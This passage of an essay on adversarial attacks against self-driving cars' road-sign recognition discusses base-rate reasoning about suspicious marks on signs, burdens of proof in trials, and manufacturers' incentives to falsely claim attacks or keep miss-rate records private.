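A manufacturer could falsely claim an attack to hide an ordinary fault. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 missed signs result from attacks, and investigators find suspicious marks in 95% of those cases but also in 1% of the ordinary ones, because graffiti and old stickers are common. They would find marks in about 9.5 attacks and 100 ordinary misses, so only about 9% of the misses with suspicious marks would be attacks. Replaying the images with the mark removed would be a much better test.

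False claims of an attack are more useful in some trials than in others because the burden of proof varies. If prosecutors charge the manufacturer with manslaughter, they have to make the jury sure that its negligence caused the death, and an unresolved claim of attack might create enough doubt. But a company that knowingly gives the government a false account of an attack risks prosecution under the candour rules. The user-in-charge, by contrast, has to prove that the self-driving feature was on and that no request to take over had expired, which may be impossible without the company's logs.

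The attacker can argue that the car would have missed the sign anyway. To answer him, prosecutors need to know how often the car misses unaltered signs, and the manufacturer has the best data on that. If its records show frequent misses, they weaken the case against the attacker and strengthen a case against the manufacturer, so the manufacturer has a reason to keep them private even when the attacker is the one on trial.
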